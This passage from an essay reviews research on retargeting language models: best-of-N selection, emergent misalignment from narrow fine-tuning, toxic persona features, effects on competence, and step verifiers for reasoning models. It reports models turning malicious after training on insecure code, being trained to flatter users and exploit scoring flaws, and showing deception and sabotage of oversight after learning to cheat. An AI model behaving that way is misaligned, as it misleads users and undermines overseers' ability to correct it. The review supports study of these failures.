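With a typical error of 0.05, this is about 0.06 when the best answer has a probability of 4%, and 0.125 when it has a probability of 1%. More samples can't remove the shortfall, and they can favour overrated answers, as a wider search can in a robot controller. In tests on school mathematics, accuracy first rose with $N$ and then fell. *Efficient Best-of-N policy evaluation for inference-time alignment* (2026) shows the same pattern for three language models. The reward model's score for the chosen answer kept rising throughout.

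Huang and colleagues propose a more cautious selection rule that doesn't get worse as $N$ grows. *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* (Sriraman and Block, 2026) shows that best-of-$N$ itself, with a well-chosen $N$, is optimal under minimal conditions when judged by how often its answer would win a comparison with another answer. Neither result helps with a goal that the language model's answers almost never serve by chance.

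### How little training changes broad behaviour

Developers can also retarget a language model by training it further, sometimes with very little data. Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 programming requests answered with insecure code. The model then gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to programming, an effect the researchers called emergent misalignment.

Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, reproduced the effect with bad advice about health, law, car repair and other subjects. They also produced it by reinforcement learning with a grader that rewarded bad answers. The reinforcement learning result is informative because the model received only a score, with no examples of malice to copy. Wang and colleagues suggest that training selects a pattern of behaviour that the model already represents.

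Reversing the change took even less training. Wang and colleagues trained the insecure-code model on secure code for 35 steps of four examples each, and its misalignment score fell to 0.1%. The same amount of training on correct health advice instead reduced the score to 0.5%. These 140 examples were about 2% of the number that caused the problem. This would count as brief retraining in the classification of retargeting effort, the case in which the earlier break-even calculation favours a network over a planner.

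The repair was incomplete, since a broader evaluation found some misaligned behaviours still above their original level after 180 steps. The model retrained on health advice was also more likely to write insecure code than the one retrained on secure code. The health advice seems to have suppressed the spread of the bad behaviour more than it suppressed the original habit of writing insecure code. Wang and colleagues caution that light fine-tuning may not remove other kinds of misalignment.

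Other traits need similar amounts of data. *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026) trained models with 7 to 20 billion parameters. It used about 20 examples, each seen ten times, to make models sycophantic (prone to flatter or agree with the user), and about 1,000 examples to make models exploit flaws in how their work is scored.

Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods*, studied where such changes spread. They combined three subjects (medicine, finance and sports) with four tasks (advising, tutoring, critiquing and summarizing), and trained models on harmful answers from one combination at a time. Misalignment spread more readily to the same task in a new subject than to a new task in the same subject. Training on aligned answers from almost any combination reversed the misalignment.

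They also built an artificial version without harmful content. A small model learned two ways to answer each puzzle, such as naming the first or the last item in a sequence. They trained it to prefer one way everywhere, then to use the other on a single combination of subject and task. The new preference spread to other combinations, and it spread more broadly on tasks the model had already learned well. Retargeting takes little training here because the model already has both competences and only has to switch between them.

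### A changed goal or a changed persona

Wang and colleagues studied what fine-tuning had changed in GPT-4o using a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's activations into features. They found a "toxic persona" feature that is active on speech by morally questionable characters. Strengthening this feature made the original model misaligned, and weakening it reduced misalignment in the fine-tuned models. Several other influential features were related to sarcasm.

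Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, found similar features in four downloadable models. Strengthening a single feature produced misalignment rates of up to 62%. When they searched a million web documents for text related to these features, they found recurring stories about villains and domination. This supports the view that the model learned the character in pretraining, before anyone trained it to be an assistant.

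Persona vectors are directions in a model's activations that correspond to traits such as sycophancy. Adding such a vector to the activations strengthens the trait. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) follows these vectors through saved copies of OLMo 3 from different stages of pretraining.

A trait with a persona vector is still harder to isolate than a goal stored in its own slot. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) describes two earlier attempts to stop a trait from developing by penalizing its features or direction during training. In one, training had circumvented the penalty by the second pass through the data. In the other, the model came to represent the trait along different directions. Blocking a whole set of directions worked better, and the misalignment didn't return in a second pass.

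An agent whose goal has changed should pursue the new result competently, looking for another route if one is blocked. A changed persona could instead produce sinister answers with no plan behind them. Most of the evidence on emergent misalignment can't distinguish the two, because it comes from single answers to questions such as what the model would do as ruler of the world. Strengthening the toxic persona feature made GPT-4o write like a comically evil character, which looks more like role-play than a new goal.

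Wang and colleagues, however, report that models trained to cheat on real programming tasks showed more deception and sabotage of oversight, even though they scored zero on the main misalignment test. Such behaviour could serve a goal, but it could also be a habit of cheating that spread to similar situations.

Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, list several explanations for behaviour that looks like pursuit of a bad goal, including role-play, ambiguous instructions and a learned habit of finishing the task. They also found that the measured misalignment rate for the same answers ranged from 3.7% to 12.9%, depending on the AI judge and cut-off used. Fine-tuning a model on harmless but unusual data, such as unpopular tastes in art, gave a rate of 5.9%, so a small rise in such scores may reflect unusual training data.

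### What happens to competence

Easy retargeting would be less impressive if it damaged the model's abilities. Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, fine-tuned eight downloadable models on 13 datasets known to cause emergent misalignment. They measured eight kinds of bad behaviour outside the subject of the training data, the share of answers that made sense, and general ability, which they tested with science questions, school mathematics and instruction following. The misalignment column in the table gives the increase in bad behaviour as a fraction of the largest increase possible. For example, a rise from 20% to 40% is a quarter of the possible 80-point rise, or 0.25.

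| Model | Rise in misaligned behaviour | Change in ability (points) | Change in coherent answers (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral 3 14B | 0.565 | −6.7 | −23.0 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.306 | −1.7 | −11.1 |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.236 | +1.0 | −26.5 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 0.220 | +1.3 | −14.2 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.217 | −5.9 | −16.7 |
| Qwen3 32B | 0.197 | +0.6 | −12.9 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.079 | +0.3 | −0.9 |
| Qwen3.8 27B | 0.001 | +0.2 | −0.1 |

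Six models kept their ability scores within 1.7 points, so fine-tuning can change how a model behaves across many subjects with little effect on its performance on standard tests. But coherence fell in every model, and by more than ten points in six of them. Qwen3 8B improved slightly on the ability tests, while the share of its free-form answers that made sense fell by about 25 percentage points. Because the misalignment scores leave out incoherent answers, the scores for these models are based on fewer answers, which may not be representative.

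The two newest models changed least. Domingues and colleagues suggest a technical reason for Qwen3.8. Their fine-tuning method adds small adjustable parts to certain layers, but most of Qwen3.8's layers combine information across tokens by a different mechanism, which those parts don't modify. Full retraining might therefore change the model more. They also fine-tuned each model only once per dataset, so the differences between models are uncertain.

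The new dispositions varied among the fine-tuned models. Domingues and colleagues compared pairs of models with identical scores on the eight questions that most earlier studies used. In 68% of these pairs, at least one of the eight behaviours differed by more than 0.20, most often deception. If fine-tuning had replaced one goal with one other goal, we would expect more uniform results.

*Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) raises the possibility that fine-tuning damages the model's ability to keep characters distinct, rather than leaving its range of characters intact and moving the assistant toward the harmful ones. To test this, the paper proposes fine-tuning on harmful data while training the model to answer questionnaires in each character's voice as it did before. If the assistant still became harmful, the change wouldn't depend on that damage.

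All of these experiments test whether a model's behaviour changed and whether its old abilities survived, but none tests how competently it pursues the new objective. For example, they don't show whether a model that recommends robbing a bank could plan the robbery as well as it plans a holiday.

### Reasoning models as partly explicit planners

Reasoning models write out a long chain of thought before they answer. They try an approach, check it, abandon it and try another, which resembles a search. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) traces them to the idea of generating many solutions, evaluating them with an outside signal and making the successful ones more probable. The signal can come from a program that checks answers, a trained reward model or both. As in AlphaZero, training builds the results of these evaluations into the network. Unlike AlphaZero's search, an ordinary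 chain of thought has no separate code to score the outcomes, so the network that proposes a step also determines whether it is kept.

Some of this habit of deliberation is easy to transfer. In *Logit Arithmetic Elicits Long Reasoning Capabilities Without Training*, Zhang, Khalifa and colleagues (2025) used the steering formula with a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model and its untuned version to steer Qwen2.5 32B, which had no training in long reasoning. Its average score on six tests of mathematics, science and programming rose from 35.0 to 42.5, compared with 60.2 for a version trained to reason on 800,000 examples. Steering sometimes made the large model write "Wait" and reconsider where it would otherwise have continued.

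*On Predictability of Reinforcement Learning Dynamics for Large Language Models* (2025) similarly reports that reinforcement learning changes a small number of critical tokens and leaves most of the model's output unchanged. Both results suggest that the network already had much of its competence before it learned to deliberate, and that a modest change in behavior makes more of that competence usable.

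A reasoning model can pursue an unfamiliar goal described in its prompt by writing down options and comparing them with the description, much as a planner would. This makes it more flexible than the language models that chose a rhyme in advance. But the description is an input, like the goal in a goal-conditioned policy, and the weights determine how the model interprets it and which considerations it raises. A commenter on *Orthogonality is expensive* guessed that language models are most flexible about goals before they are trained with rewards for outcomes, and that they keep some of this flexibility afterward.

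A model that uses the same weights to propose and judge steps can make the same mistake twice. Suppose, hypothetically, that a model gets 20% of its steps wrong. If a separate judge misses 10% of those errors, 2% of all steps are undetected errors. If the model judges its own steps and misses 80% of its errors because of the same misunderstandings that caused them, 16% of all steps are undetected errors. A separate judge could therefore help even if it were no more capable than the model.

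Several systems from 2026 divide the work of proposing and scoring steps in different ways. *VERDICT* (2026) uses one 7-billion-parameter model that reads images and text for both. The model proposes three versions of the next step, and three copies of it with different instructions score them. For example, one copy checks the step against the picture, and another checks its logic. Because the copies have the same weights as the proposer, they may miss the same errors.

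In *SAFE* (2026), an external verifier checks each step against source documents. If it finds an error, it explains the problem and suggests a correction, and the generator revises the step before continuing. *Verify to Amplify* (2026) mathematically defines this kind of verifier as a function that takes the problem and the steps so far and returns whether the last step follows, assuming the earlier ones are correct.

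*Verifier-Guided Self-Consistency* (2026) trains two models to guide a generator, one to assess whether a step is correct and the other to assess whether to continue from it. To train them, the researchers had each generator write three solutions to each of 10,828 questions, then sampled ten continuations from every intermediate step. If the goal changed, the correctness model should still be usable, like a world model, because whether an algebraic step is valid doesn't depend on why anyone wants the answer. A model that learns from how a generator's continuations turn out is closer to a value function, so it would go out of date.

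Checking each step can also make rare answers easier to find. Suppose a new goal requires ten steps in a row, and the generator proposes the right one 10% of the time at each point. A judge that evaluates only complete solutions would need about ten billion of them to find a good one. A reliable judge of single steps would need about ten proposals per step, or 100 in all. This assumes that the judge can recognize a useful step toward the new goal, which is harder than recognizing a valid one. Checking steps also fails if the generator never proposes one of the ten, although feedback like *SAFE*'s on what to try could then help.
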